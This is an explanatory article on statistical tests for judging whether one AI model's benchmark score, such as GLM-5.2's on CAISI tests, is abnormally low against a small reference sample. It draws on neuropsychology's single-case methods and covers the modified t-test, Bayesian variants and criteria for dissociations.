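# Testing whether an AI model's weakness or strength in one category is real when the reference sample is small

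## What does it mean to call a model unusually weak at one thing?

Single-case comparison is a branch of applied statistics for judging one individual's test score against the scores of a small group. Neuropsychologists developed most of its methods for patients with brain damage, because each patient's injury is different and a single patient may be the only source of data on a given impairment. People who evaluate AI models face a similar problem when a new model does far worse, or far better, on one kind of task than the handful of models tested beside it. They have to decide whether the difference reflects a real weakness or strength.

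The *case* is the single model or patient whose scores are in question. The *reference sample* is the set of models or people that the evaluator compares the case with (neuropsychologists call them controls). A *category* is a group of test items that should all draw on one ability or domain, such as cybersecurity or naming objects.

For example, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the US government office that tests AI models, assessed GLM-5.2 in July 2026. GLM-5.2 is a model from the Chinese company Z.ai that anyone can download. One of the tests, PortBench, requires a model to rewrite a command-line program in a different programming language, and the score is the share of hidden test cases the new version passes. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) reports PortBench scores of 41.7% for GLM-5.2, 80.1% for Anthropic's Mythos Preview, 78.0% for OpenAI's GPT-5.5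 and 60.7% for Anthropic's Opus 4.8. On GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, GLM-5.2 scored 91.4% and the other three scored between 90.9% and 95.5%. Here GLM-5.2 is the case, the three American models are the reference sample, and software engineering is the category.

It is tempting to conclude that GLM-5.2 has a particular weakness in software. That conclusion runs together three claims, and each needs different evidence.

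### Three questions about one low score

**Does the model score below a named rival on these items?** This is the narrowest claim, and checking it takes only the two scores and their *standard errors*. A standard error is how far a score would typically move if the evaluator drew new items from the same pool. On PortBench it is 4.5 points for GLM-5.2 and 4.0 for Opus 4.8. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) combines two such errors by taking the square root of the sum of their squares, which gives 6.0 points here. GLM-5.2 scores 19 points below Opus 4.8, with a 95% confidence interval from about 7 to 31, so luck in the choice of tasks is unlikely to explain the gap. On GPQA Diamond, GLM-5.2 is half a point ahead, but each score has a standard error of 2.0, so the lead is too small to show which model is better.

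Score gaps too small to distinguish from noise are common. The paper *evalci* (2026), which presents a software library for comparing evaluation scores, re-analysed a public comparison of many models and found that a third of the gaps between neighbours on the leaderboard were not statistically significant after correction for the number of comparisons. Evaluators can estimate a gap more precisely with *item-level data*, the record of which items each model solved. If the same items tend to be hard for both models, subtracting their scores item by item removes some of the shared noise. In one of Miller's worked examples, this cuts the variance of the estimated gap by a third.

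A model can score clearly below every reference model and still be an ordinary member of their population, because one model has to score lowest. If GLM-5.2 were a random draw from the same population as its three references, it would have the lowest of the four scores one time in four. To call its score a *deficit*, an evaluator has to show that it is abnormally low for that population, which requires estimating how much scores normally vary within it.

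**Is the weakness special to the category?** A model might do abnormally badly on PortBench because it does badly on anything difficult. To show that the weakness is specific to software, evaluators need to test the model in a second category and show that the gap between its two scores is abnormally large. Neuropsychologists call such a gap a *dissociation*, and their criteria for one require more than comparing two percentages by eye. Official reports include such claims. In its evaluation of DeepSeek V3.1, CAISI wrote that the model's gap to the best US models was largest in software engineering and cyber. An assessment limited to cyber, such as the one that CAISI and the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) made of the Chinese model Kimi K3, cannot support such a claim however low the scores, because it includes no other category to compare them with.

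### Measuring how unusual a score is

The *mean* of the reference sample is its ordinary average. The *standard deviation* (SD) describes how far the members typically lie from that mean: square each member's distance from the mean, add up the squares, divide by the number of members minus one, and take the square root. A *z-score* expresses the case's distance from the mean in standard deviations:

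$$z = \frac{\text{case score} - \text{reference mean}}{\text{reference SD}}$$

The table applies this to four of CAISI's benchmarks. ExploitBench tests whether a model can turn a known software flaw into a working attack, and FrontierScience consists of olympiad-level science problems. The last three columns are calculated from the published scores.

| Benchmark | GLM-5.2 | Mythos Preview | Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 | Reference mean | Reference SD | z |
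|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PortBench | 41.7 | 80.1 | 60.7 | 78.0 | 72.9 | 10.6 | −2.9 |
| ExploitBench | 21.4 | 57.2 | 38.1 | 40.7 | 45.3 | 10.4 | −2.3 |
| FrontierScience | 74.5 | 83.0 | 79.5 | 79.0 | 80.5 | 2.2 | −2.8 |
| GPQA Diamond | 91.4 | 92.9 | 90.9 | 95.5 | 93.1 | 2.3 | −0.7 |

GLM-5.2 trails the references by 31 points on PortBench and by 6 on FrontierScience, but the two shortfalls are almost equal in standard deviations because the three reference scores are so close together on FrontierScience. The case for a special weakness in software is therefore much less obvious than the raw percentages suggest. This comparison does not establish a weakness in science either. The standard error of each FrontierScience score is about 3 points, which is larger than the references' standard deviation of 2.2, so their close agreement may be luck.

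The z-score also depends on which models are in the reference sample. CAISI's results include one more model, DeepSeek V4 Pro, which scored 43.8% on PortBench. Adding it as a fourth reference lowers the mean to about 66, raises the SD to 17, and moves GLM-5.2's z-score from −2.9 to −1.4, even though GLM-5.2's own score is unchanged.

*Correlation* measures how closely two sets of scores rise and fall together, on a scale from −1 to 1, where 0 means no linear relation. It determines how large a gap between two categories is normal, which is why it matters for dissociations. Even a modest gap between software and science scores is rare if models that do well on software nearly always do well on science too, whereas large gaps are common if the two abilities vary independently.

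A *p-value* is the probability of a result at least as extreme as the one observed if the case were an ordinary member of the reference population. Rittmo and McIntosh's *The R package singcar* gives a worked example from neuropsychology. DF is a patient who cannot recognise shapes by sight after damage to both sides of her brain. When two objects weigh the same, healthy people feel the smaller one as heavier. Researchers suspected that DF would not experience this illusion normally when she could judge size only by eye, so they compared her with 28 healthy people. Her score on the visual version of the illusion was 1.75 SDs below the mean, with p = 0.048, meaning that a healthy person would score that low or lower about 5% of the time. This counts as a deficit under the usual convention that a p-value below 0.05 is significant.

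DF also scored below average on the touch version, by 0.78 SDs. The gap between the two versions was far from significant (p = 0.32). So the data support the claim that DF's visual illusion is abnormally weak, but not that the weakness is specific to vision.

A test's *false positive rate* is how often it reports a deficit or dissociation when there is none. A valid test with a threshold of 0.05 does this for one ordinary case in twenty. Treating a z-score as exact when there are only a few references produces more false positives, which the modified t-test in the next section corrects for. *Power* is how often a test detects a deficit or dissociation of a given true size, and it is low in single-case work. Rittmo and McIntosh calculate that for a patient whose true score is 2 SDs below the mean, a test with 16 controls finds the deficit 58% of the time. So despite her p-value of 0.32, DF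 may have a real dissociation that the test with 28 controls failed to detect.

### Items and runs, or members of the reference sample

Chance enters the comparison in two places. It enters first through the items in the test and the runs on which the evaluator scored them. Miller treats the items as a random draw from a much larger pool that nobody sees. For $n$ independent items, he writes the variance of a model's overall score as

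$$\frac{\text{Var}(x) + \mathbb{E}[\sigma^2]}{n}$$

where $\text{Var}(x)$ reflects how much the model's average success differs from item to item, and $\mathbb{E}[\sigma^2]$ is the average noise from run to run on the same item. Repeating each item reduces only the run-to-run noise. In an example where the model's chance of success is spread evenly between 0 and 1, two runs per item cut the total variance by a third, four runs cut it by half, and no number of runs can cut it by more than two thirds. Adding items shrinks both terms, provided that the new items are independent. On DROP, a reading test in which many questions share a passage, Miller found that the correct standard error was three times the naive one.

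These formulas also assume that the pool of items is the right one. Infosecurity Magazine's *Chinese AI Models Top Vulnerability Discovery New Test* describes a security vendor's test on web applications with planted flaws, in which DeepSeek V4.1 Flash and GLM 5.3, the successor to GLM-5.2, matched or beat the five American models tested. A single test with three runs per model is weak evidence, but "cyber" plainly covers several pools of items, and a standard error computed on one pool doesn't reflect how results might differ on the others.

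The choice of references is a second source of random error. Even if CAISI had unlimited PortBench tasks and knew each model's true score exactly, it would still have only three references. If models in the population differ with an SD of $\tau$, the mean of $m$ references typically misses the population mean by $\tau/\sqrt{m}$, and adding items does not reduce this error. With $\tau$ near 10 points and three references, the error is about 6 points.

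The estimate of the spread is even less reliable. If true scores follow a normal (bell-shaped) distribution, three references with an SD of 10.6 are compatible, at 95% confidence, with a population SD anywhere from 5.5 to 67 points. No set of scores between 0 and 100 can have an SD above 50, so the three models put no useful upper limit on the spread. Running four times as many tasks would halve the standard errors of 4.5 and 4.0 points and make the comparison with Opus 4.8 much more precise, but it would barely help show whether 41.7% is abnormal.

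### Why reference samples stay small

Neuropsychologists compare a patient with controls of similar age and education, who take time to find and test. Rittmo and McIntosh note that control samples sometimes have fewer than ten members.

The first shortage in AI evaluation is of comparable models. To compare DeepSeek V4 Pro's costs with those of an American model, CAISI excluded American models that performed significantly worse on public benchmarks or cost significantly more per token, which left only GPT-5.4 mini. Reference models, unlike healthy volunteers, also go out of date. Barry, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, already ranks GLM-5.3 as the strongest open-weight model in cyber, so the July comparison describes a set of models that has since changed.

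Long tasks make testing slower and more expensive. Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* reports that AISI spent five months building Zero Energy, a simulated company network for testing whether models can break in unaided. The published comparison covers three models. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) puts the median run at 15.4 hours and $168 for GPT-6.2 Astra, and at 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra. Both solved the network in every completed run, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. If GPT-5.6 Sol were the model being assessed, the two reference models would both score 100%, so their standard deviation would be zero and a z-score could not be computed.

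Question-and-answer tests are cheaper and have larger reference samples. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* reports that Scale AI ran roughly 30 models on DualChem, a 600-question chemistry benchmark it developed with CAISI (now called CAISSI). Experts wrote the questions and PhD-level reviewers checked them. To get human scores as well, an evaluator would have to pay similarly qualified people to take the test, so human reference samples for expert tasks also tend to be small.

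### People, models and altered copies

The meaning of "abnormal" depends on the population the references represent. If the references are people, the population might be healthy adults of a certain age or working security engineers, and an evaluator can at least say who belongs to it. But the choice of items can bias the comparison. GPQA Diamond keeps only questions that both expert validators answered correctly and most non-experts got wrong. Those experts therefore have perfect scores on it, and a model may look weak beside them partly because of how the questions were selected.

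When the references are models, nobody has a settled definition of the population. It could be the leading American models, all open-weight models, or everything released in the past year. The choice matters, because GLM-5.2's PortBench score looked very different once a single Chinese model was added to the sample. The reference models are also related to one another, since models from one developer often share data and training methods. CAISI compared the Chinese model Kimi K2 Thinking with six others, three from DeepSeek and two from OpenAI. Those six provide less information about how models in general vary than six unrelated models would.

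Researchers can also build a reference sample from *altered copies of one model*, made by retraining it from different random starting points, removing components or changing its instructions. Copies are plentiful, and researchers can use them to test whether a particular alteration has an unusual effect, but not whether the original model is unusual among models, because every copy is a variant of that model. Comparing copies also shows how much of an apparent weakness comes from the set-up. For example, CAISI gave GLM-5.2 a prompt supplied by Z.ai for the mathematics tests, and the scores were 5–10% lower without it. On one of those tests, PUMaC 2024, the three American reference models all scored between 96.4% and 97.7%, so a copy of GLM-5.2 without the prompt would have looked markedly weak in mathematics.

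## How is one model's score tested against a small reference sample?

On PortBench, GLM-5.2 scored 2.9 reference standard deviations below the mean of the three American models that CAISI tested beside it. An evaluator who treated that as a z-score from a normal distribution would report a one-tailed p = 0.002 and call the score a deficit. The usual test for comparing one case with a small sample gives p = 0.063 on the same four scores. This p-value is higher because the test accounts for the uncertainty in estimating a population's mean and spread from only three models.

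### Why a z-score overstates the evidence

The one-in-600 figure would be correct if 72.9% and 10.6 points were the mean and SD of the whole population of comparable models, but they are estimates from three of its members. An error in the mean can move the z-score in either direction, but the SD is more often too small than too large because, as Rittmo and McIntosh explain, the variance of a small sample has a skewed distribution. With three references drawn from a normal distribution, the sample SD is below the true SD 63% of the time and below half of it 22% of the time. When the SD is too small, the tested model's score looks further from the mean than it is.

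Suppose the case and the references all come from the same normal distribution, so there is no real deficit. The evaluator declares a deficit whenever z falls below −1.645, the cutoff for the lowest 5% of a normal distribution. If the evaluator knew the population's mean and SD, the false positive rate would be 5%. Estimating them from five references raises the rate to about 10%, and estimating them from three raises it to 14.5%.

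### The modified t-test

The remedy starts from the gap one should expect between an ordinary new member of the population and the reference mean. The new member's score varies around the population mean with variance $\sigma^2$. The mean of $n$ references also varies around it, with variance $\sigma^2/n$. These two sources of variation are independent, so their variances add up to $\sigma^2(n+1)/n$. The modified t-test divides the observed gap by the square root of that sum, with the sample SD $s$ standing in for the unknown $\sigma$:

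$$t = \frac{y^* - \bar{y}}{s\sqrt{\frac{n+1}{n}}}$$

Here $y^*$ is the case's score and $\bar{y}$ is the reference mean. If the case is an ordinary member of the population, this ratio follows a *t distribution* with $n-1$ degrees of freedom. A t distribution resembles the normal curve but has heavier tails, which allow for the chance that $s$ is too small. The tails get heavier as the *degrees of freedom* (the number of independent deviations used to compute $s$) decrease.

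Rittmo and McIntosh trace the formula to Sokal and Rohlf, who proposed it for biologists in 1981. Crawford and Howell popularised it in neuropsychology in 1998, so many researchers call it the Crawford-Howell test. It is the ordinary two-sample t-test with a single score as one of the samples. The ordinary test has $n_1 + n_2 - 2$ degrees of freedom, which becomes $n - 1$ with one case and $n$ references. A single score has no spread, so the estimate of $s$ comes from the references alone.

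On PortBench the gap is 41.7 − 72.9 = −31.2 points. The denominator is 10.65 × √(4/3) = 12.3 points, so t = −2.54. With two degrees of freedom, 6.3% of the t distribution lies below that value, compared with the z-score's 0.2%. Most of the increase comes from the t distribution's heavy tails. With the square-root factor but a normal curve, p would be only about 0.6%.

The modified t-test holds the false positive rate at 5% for any number of references if scores in the population are normally distributed. But when the sample is small, a model's score must lie much further from the sample mean to be significant than it would with a large sample.

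| References | False positives with a z-test | SDs below the mean needed for p < 0.05 with the modified t-test |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 14.5% | 3.37 |
| 5 | 10.4% | 2.34 |
| 10 | 7.6% | 1.92 |
| 28 | 5.9% | 1.73 |

With these three references, GLM-5.2 would have had to score below 37.0% on PortBench to count as having a deficit.

All these p-values are *one-tailed*, meaning they cover only scores as low as the case's or lower. A *two-tailed* p-value also covers scores equally far above the mean, and for GLM-5.2 it is 0.126. The one-tailed version suits an evaluator who set out to look for a weakness. An evaluator who chose the test's direction after seeing the low score should use the two-tailed version.

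The Crawford-Howell method tests the hypothesis that the case's score is an observation from the reference population. Corballis claimed in a 2009 position paper that it does not test this hypothesis. *On comparing a single case with a control sample*, a reply to that paper, rejects his claim and argues that the hypothesis is a legitimate concern for researchers as well as clinicians. The formula does not describe the other population to which an abnormal case might belong. A significant result for GLM-5.2 would therefore mean that its score is hard to explain as a draw from the reference population, but would not show what kind of model GLM-5.2 is instead.

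### The p-value as a share of the population

The one-tailed p-value is also an estimate of how much of the reference population would score lower than the case. Rittmo and McIntosh give a short proof. Let $Y$ be the score of a new member of the population. The aim is to find the probability that $Y$ is below $y^*$. Subtracting $\bar{y}$ from both sides and dividing both by the same positive number leaves the inequality true, so

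$$P(Y < y^*) = P\left(\frac{Y - \bar{y}}{s\sqrt{\frac{n+1}{n}}} < \frac{y^* - \bar{y}}{s\sqrt{\frac{n+1}{n}}}\right)$$

The left side of the inner inequality is the modified t-statistic of an ordinary member, so it follows a t distribution with $n-1$ degrees of freedom. The right side is the case's t-value. The probability is therefore the area of the t distribution below that value, which is the one-tailed p-value. For GLM-5.2, an estimated 6.3% of comparable models would score below 41.7% on PortBench.

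The proof treats $\bar{y}$ and $s$ as random on the left and fixed on the right, so the result holds on average over many possible reference samples. If we repeatedly drew three models and marked the point 2.93 sample SDs below their mean, an average of 6.3% of the population would lie below the mark. For any particular three models, the share could be close to zero or several times 6.3%, and the p-value alone doesn't show how much it varies.

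### GLM-5.2 across nine benchmarks

CAISI tested GLM-5.2 and the three American models on nine capability benchmarks. Besides those already described, they include CTF-Archive Diamond, a set of hacking puzzles; SWE-Bench Verified, a set of real software bugs to fix; and OTIS AIME and SMT, which use problems from school mathematics competitions. The table shows the results of both tests for all nine benchmarks. All columns after the second are calculated from CAISI's scores, and all p-values are one-tailed.

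| Benchmark | GLM-5.2 | Reference mean | Reference SD | z | p from z | t | p from modified t-test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PortBench | 41.7 | 72.9 | 10.6 | −2.93 | 0.002 | −2.54 | 0.063 |
| SWE-Bench Verified | 75.3 | 85.9 | 4.4 | −2.40 | 0.008 | −2.07 | 0.087 |
| ExploitBench | 21.4 | 45.3 | 10.4 | −2.31 | 0.010 | −2.00 | 0.092 |
| CTF-Archive Diamond | 39.3 | 61.5 | 11.6 | −1.91 | 0.028 | −1.66 | 0.120 |
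| FrontierScience | 74.5 | 80.5 | 2.2 | −2.75 | 0.003 | −2.38 | 0.070 |
| GPQA Diamond | 91.4 | 93.1 | 2.3 | −0.74 | 0.231 | −0.64 | 0.294 |
| PUMaC 2024 | 95.5 | 97.1 | 0.7 | −2.45 | 0.007 | −2.12 | 0.084 |
| OTIS AIME 2025 | 98.6 | 98.9 | 1.6 | −0.17 | 0.432 | −0.15 | 0.448 |
| SMT 2025 | 97.8 | 96.5 | 2.0 | +0.68 | 0.751 | +0.59 | 0.692 |

An evaluator using z-scores would report a deficit on six of the nine benchmarks, but the modified t-test does not support one on any of them. The clearest example is PUMaC, where the z-score gives p = 0.007 even though GLM-5.2's shortfall of 1.6 points amounts to less than one of the 55 problems. As on FrontierScience, the p-value is small because the three reference scores are so close together.

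These results don't show that GLM-5.2 is an ordinary member of the group. With only three reference models, the test can detect only very large deficits. Six of the nine p-values lie between 0.06 and 0.12, all in the same direction, but this is weaker evidence than it would be if the results were independent, because all nine compare GLM-5.2 with the same three models. The mathematics scores are also close to 100%, where a normal distribution fits poorly. GPT-5.5 scored exactly 100% on OTIS AIME, for example, so no model can score much above average on that test.

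### Tests that look similar and fail

Crawford and Garthwaite (2012), in *Single case research in neuropsychology*, examined five methods that researchers have used to compare a case with controls, all based on a t distribution. Three were the same test in different forms, with false positive rates even higher than those of the z-score. The other two, the Crawford-Howell test and a method introduced by Barton and colleagues, kept the rate under control. Barton's method calculates a *prediction interval*, the range that should contain the score of a new member of the population, and checks whether the case falls outside it. The two methods are equivalent as significance tests. On PortBench, the two-sided 95% prediction interval from the three American models runs from 20% to 126%, and GLM-5.2 is well inside it. The upper limit is impossibly high because three scores can rule out very little.

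The one-sample t-test, which most statistics software offers, gives too many false positives here. It tests whether a group's mean differs from a fixed number, and an evaluator might enter the tested model's score as that number. But as the CBU statistics Wiki's *Comparing a single (patient) score to controls* notes, this treats the score as a constant, whereas the Crawford-Howell test assumes that it varies as much as the reference models' scores do. The one-sample test therefore divides the difference between the score and the reference mean by the uncertainty of the mean alone, $s/\sqrt{n}$. This shrinks as the sample grows, so the false positive rate rises from about 22% with five references to 30% with ten and 38% with 28.

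*Crawford-Howell (1998) t-test* (2012), a blog post by a cognitive neuropsychologist, explains why more data makes the one-sample test worse. With more controls, the test becomes better at detecting that the case differs from the *mean*, and nearly everybody differs from the mean. With an unlimited number of controls, a one-tailed test would flag half of all healthy people. A patient should count as impaired only if the score is below most of the controls, for example below 95% of them. The share of people below a given score depends on the spread of the population, whatever the sample size.

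Crawford and Garthwaite took the popularity of the three faulty versions as a sign that some neuropsychologists confuse single-case research with group studies, and that researchers often take less care over statistics than over the rest of a single-case study. In 2005, they had already used simulations to study false positives in tests of the difference between a case's scores on two tasks. According to Rittmo and McIntosh's summary, converting the difference to a z-score produced more false positives than a revised test, whose false positive rate barely exceeded the intended 5% even with five controls.

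Software can reintroduce the problem in a milder form. *How to decide whether a single subject score is significantly different* (2022), a tutorial with Python code, correctly warns against z-scores from small samples. But its version of the Crawford and Howell test divides the gap by $s$ alone, omitting the factor $\sqrt{(n+1)/n}$, before looking up the result in a t distribution with $n-1$ degrees of freedom. A second function, for brain images, multiplies by $\sqrt{n/(n-1)}$, but this only converts one formula for the SD into another.

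The omission has a small effect on average, raising the false positive rate from 5% to 6.4% with three references. But it changes the result on PortBench. Without the factor, GLM-5.2's p-value is 0.0496, just below the conventional 0.05 threshold, so an evaluator who copied the code would report a significant deficit in software engineering.

Makowski's *R/crawford.test.R*, part of a package for the statistical language R, includes the factor but has other problems. Its frequentist function reports a two-tailed p-value and uses it to calculate the percentage of the population that scored higher than the case. For GLM-5.2 that would be 87%, when the estimate from the one-tailed p-value is 94%. The Bayesian function treats any result below 0.1 as significant by default. Given the PortBench scores, the Bayesian function would describe GLM-5.2 as significantly lower than the references, and the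 frequentist function would not.

### Why the comparison with Opus 4.8 alone is so much clearer

The 19-point gap between GLM-5.2 and Opus 4.8 on PortBench is 3.2 standard errors, which gives a two-tailed p-value of about 0.002. When the reference sample also includes Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, which scored even higher than Opus 4.8, the modified t-test gives a p-value of 0.063. This seems contradictory, because the p-value rises even though the added models make GLM-5.2 look worse.

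But the standard errors reflect only the choice of tasks. The modified t-test compares the gap with the differences between reference models, which are large on PortBench. Opus 4.8 trails Mythos Preview by 19.4 points, a gap of 4.1 standard errors that is slightly larger than GLM-5.2's gap to Opus 4.8. If two reference models can really differ by 19 points, a gap of that size is not a sign that a model is abnormal.

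The squared standard errors of the three references average about 10, and the variance between their scores is 113, so chance in the choice of tasks accounts for roughly 9% of that variance. If CAISI had eliminated this chance variation without changing the average scores, the SD would have fallen from 10.6 to about 10.2, and the p-value would still have been about 0.06.

### How large the difference is, and how uncertain

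A p-value depends on both the size of a difference and the amount of data behind it. To report the size alone, neuropsychologists use the z-score, which they write as $Z_{CC}$ (for "case-controls") when used this way. Although the z-score fails as a significance test in small samples, it works as an *effect size*, a measure of how big a difference is, because its scale does not depend on the number of references. Crawford and Garthwaite concluded from their comparison of t-tests that researchers should report an effect size along with the p-value.

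An effect size from three references is a rough estimate, and researchers can put an interval around it with the *non-central t distribution*. This extends the ordinary t distribution, which describes a t-statistic when the true difference is zero, to cases where there is a true difference. Its non-centrality parameter, $\delta$, depends on the size of that difference. The calculation for GLM-5.2 goes as follows.

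1. Multiply the effect size by $\sqrt{n}$, which gives −2.93 × 1.73 = −5.08. This quantity follows a non-central t distribution with $n-1$ degrees of freedom, and its $\delta$ is $\sqrt{n}$ times the case's true distance from the population mean in population SDs.
2. Search for the value of $\delta$ that would put −5.08 at the 97.5th percentile of the distribution, and for the value that would put it at the 2.5th percentile. These are −10.08 and −0.21.
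3. Divide both by $\sqrt{n}$ to return to the original scale. The 95% confidence interval for the effect size runs from −5.82 to −0.12.
4. Look up each limit on the normal curve to find the share of the population below the case.

The last step gives an interval from practically 0% to 45%, and the single figure of 6.3% shows almost none of this uncertainty. GLM-5.2's score on PortBench could be so low that practically no comparable model would do as badly, or it could be only slightly below average.

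Rittmo and McIntosh print $n$ instead of $\sqrt{n}$ as the divisor in step 3, which appears to be a misprint. Their software's output for DF, the patient who cannot recognise shapes by sight, is consistent with dividing by $\sqrt{n}$. Her effect size is −1.75, with an interval from −2.34 to −1.15. Dividing by $n$ would have given an interval from about −0.44 to −0.22, which does not contain her estimate.

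DF's results also show how slowly the uncertainty shrinks as the control sample grows. When healthy people judged size by eye, they perceived a difference in weight of about 0.16 grams for each cubic centimetre of difference in volume, with an SD of 0.08. DF perceived 0.03. With 28 controls, the modified t-test gives t = −1.72 on 27 degrees of freedom and p = 0.048, close to the 0.040 from a plain z-score, so the z-score's error hardly matters at this sample size. But the 95% interval for the share of healthy people who would score lower than DF still runs from 0.95% to 12.5%.

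DF's deficit is statistically significant, but it is quite possible that more than 5% of healthy people have a weaker illusion than she does. The p-value is only the best single estimate of that share. Even with 100 controls and the same mean and SD, the interval around that estimate would run from roughly 2% to 7.5%.

### The Bayesian version

A Bayesian analysis reaches the same answer by a route that is easier to picture. It treats the population's mean and SD as unknown quantities, each with a range of plausible values, and works out the case's position under many combinations of the two. Crawford and Garthwaite devised the test in 2007. It starts from a *non-informative prior*, a deliberately vague starting assumption that favours no particular mean or SD, and then repeats three steps thousands of times:

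1. Draw a random number $\psi$ from a chi-squared distribution with $n-1$ degrees of freedom, the distribution that governs how sample variances scatter around the true one. Set the population variance for this round to $\hat\sigma^2 = (n-1)s^2/\psi$.
2. Draw a random number $z$ from a standard normal distribution. Set the population mean for this round to $\hat\mu = \bar{y} + z\,\hat\sigma/\sqrt{n}$.
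3. Calculate what share of a normal population with this mean and SD would score below the case.

In one possible round for GLM-5.2 on PortBench, $\psi$ is 1.39, a typical value, and $z$ is 0.5. The population SD is then 12.8 and the mean is 76.6, so GLM-5.2 is 2.7 SDs below the mean and 0.3% of the population would score lower. In another possible round, $\psi$ is 0.3, which is low but not rare, and $z$ is −0.5. The SD is then 27.5 and the mean is 65.0, so GLM-5.2 is only 0.85 SDs below the mean and 20% of the population would score lower.

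The average share over all rounds is the Bayesian p-value, and the range that contains the middle 95% of the shares is a *credible interval*. Both agree with the results of the modified t-test and the non-central t distribution, apart from small random differences. For DF, 10,000 rounds gave p = 0.0482 and an interval from 0.94% to 12.6%. Because of this agreement, users who accept the vague prior can read the interval as the range in which the true share lies with 95% probability.

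On average across the rounds, 6.3% of comparable models would score below GLM-5.2, which gives its p-value of 0.063. In half of the rounds, the share is below 0.7%. The average is nine times that because the population SD is very large in a minority of rounds. About 4% of the rounds have an SD above 50 points, which is impossible for percentage scores. Discarding just those rounds lowers the average to 4.9%.

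That puts GLM-5.2 on the other side of the 0.05 threshold without any new data. This does not justify announcing a deficit, since the remaining rounds still rest on a normal distribution that three scores cannot confirm. It does suggest that with so few references, knowing how much models vary would help more than refining the choice of test. An evaluator with good evidence from earlier benchmarks that such models rarely differ by more than, say, 15 points could build that into the prior. The conclusion would then depend openly on that evidence, and others could dispute it.

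Crawford, Garthwaite and Ryan extended the Bayesian test in 2011 to allow for *covariates*, other characteristics that affect the score. The extended test compares the patient's score with the scores expected from controls with the same covariate value, such as people of the same age. Researchers therefore don't need to match every control closely to the patient, and can reuse one control sample for several patients. Each covariate uses up one degree of freedom, so they advise including only covariates whose correlation with the score is above about 0.3. As a demonstration, Rittmo and McIntosh added age to the analysis of DF, although its correlation was weaker than that, and her p-value rose from 0.048 to 0.052.

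Newer AI models tend to score higher, so release date would be an obvious covariate. With the three American references, adjusting for it would leave one degree of freedom, and the tested model would have to score more than six estimated SDs below its expected score to reach p < 0.05.

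## When does a weakness count as selective?

GLM-5.2 scored far below the reference mean on PortBench but close to it on GPQA Diamond. Labeling the model "impaired at software, normal at science" on this basis is not enough to show that the weakness is selective. Neuropsychologists have often inferred selective deficits in patients from this kind of contrast, and the inference produces many false dissociations.

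### Two scores on either side of a cut-off

By convention, a score more than 2 SDs below the control mean is abnormal. Gerlach, Klargaard and Starrfelt (2016), in *On the Relation between Face and Object Recognition in Developmental Prosopagnosia*, point out that someone who scores −2.01 SDs on one task and −1.99 on another would then be impaired on the first and normal on the second, even though the scores differ by only 0.02 SDs.

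The argument also depends on taking the failure to find a deficit as proof of normal ability. *Preserved Tool Knowledge in the Context of Impaired Action Knowledge* (Garcea, Dombovy and Mahon, 2013) describes a 47-year-old man whose stroke had left him unable to carry out many everyday actions with objects. In one test, he watched videos of someone pretending to use an object and chose which of two objects it was. He got 14 of 18 right (78%), while six controls averaged 90% with an SD of 8 points. His score was not significantly lower than theirs on the modified t-test (two-tailed p = 0.22). But his error rate was about twice that of the controls, and about two more mistakes would have made the difference significant. With six controls, the test cannot distinguish a mild impairment from none.

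Suppose scores on two tasks are uncorrelated and 5% of healthy people fall below the cut-off on each. Under the conventional rule, 9.5% of healthy people would then appear to have a dissociation, because they fall below the cut-off on exactly one task. The rule does worse with patients equally impaired on both tasks. If a patient's true level is exactly at both cut-offs and the measurement errors are independent, the two scores fall on opposite sides of their cut-offs half the time.

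Simulations in *Evaluation of criteria for classical dissociations in single case* (2005) confirm the pattern. The conventional criteria had a high false positive rate for healthy people and a very high one for patients with equal deficits. Crawford and Garthwaite's criteria, which also test the difference between the two scores, had a low rate for healthy people and an acceptable one for those patients. They remained reliable when the control scores were not normally distributed.

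### Why a chi-square test on the items fails too

Another shortcut is to ignore the controls and compare the patient's scores in the two categories. Suppose a patient names 20 of 40 pictures of living things and 30 of 40 of non-living things. A *chi-square test* checks whether two success rates differ by more than chance would explain. Here it gives p = 0.02, which looks like good evidence of a special problem with living things.

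The test assumes that the answers are independent. A patient who can no longer name a zebra will probably fail on the giraffe too, so 40 animals and plants provide less information than 40 unrelated items. The questions in DROP are clustered enough that the correct standard error was three times the naive one. If the patient's answers were equally clustered, the chi-square statistic would be nine times too large, and the corrected p-value would be about 0.44.

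Even if the items are independent, one category may be harder for everyone. Healthy people might also name fewer of the living things if those things were less familiar. In CAISI's results, all three American models scored lower on PortBench than on FrontierScience, Opus 4.8 by 18.8 points. A chi-square test on one test-taker can show that this person or model would probably do worse on more items from the weaker category, but not that the gap is unusual, because the test uses no data from other test-takers.

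### Classical and strong dissociations

Researchers distinguish two kinds of dissociation, following the neuropsychologist Tim Shallice. Garcea and colleagues define a *classical dissociation* as an impairment on one task but not the other, and a *strong dissociation* as an impairment on both tasks that is more severe on one. Neither definition includes a criterion for deciding whether someone is impaired or whether one impairment is sufficiently larger than the other.

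In 2003, Crawford, Garthwaite and Gray replaced these descriptions with statistical tests. Under their criteria, a patient must have a significant deficit on at least one task, and the gap between the patient's two scores must differ significantly from the gaps in the control population. The second requirement excludes the patient at −2.01 and −1.99 SDs. It also excludes DF, whose gap between vision and touch was not significant.

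| Criterion | Score on task X | Score on task Y | Gap between X and Y |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classical dissociation (2003) | Significant deficit | No significant deficit | Significant |
| Strong dissociation (2003) | Significant deficit | Significant deficit | Significant |
| McIntosh's revision | No requirement | No requirement | Significant |

The last row comes from a proposal by McIntosh (2017), which he developed in *Simple dissociations for a higher-powered neuropsychology*. He argues that only the significant gap is logically necessary. Single-case comparisons already have low power, and requiring a case to pass two tests instead of one lowers it further. In his simulations, dropping the requirement of a deficit increased the power to detect dissociations and kept the false positive rate well controlled.

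Suppose a model is 1.5 SDs below the mean on software and 0.5 SDs above it on science, in a population where the two scores correlate at 0.8. Nearly 7% of the population would score lower on software, so the model has no deficit at the usual threshold. But fewer than one model in a thousand would have a gap this large in the same direction. This is a dissociation under McIntosh's criterion but not under the 2003 criteria. His criterion also suits claims that a model is selectively *capable*, because a model that is exceptional at cyber and ordinary at everything else has no deficit.

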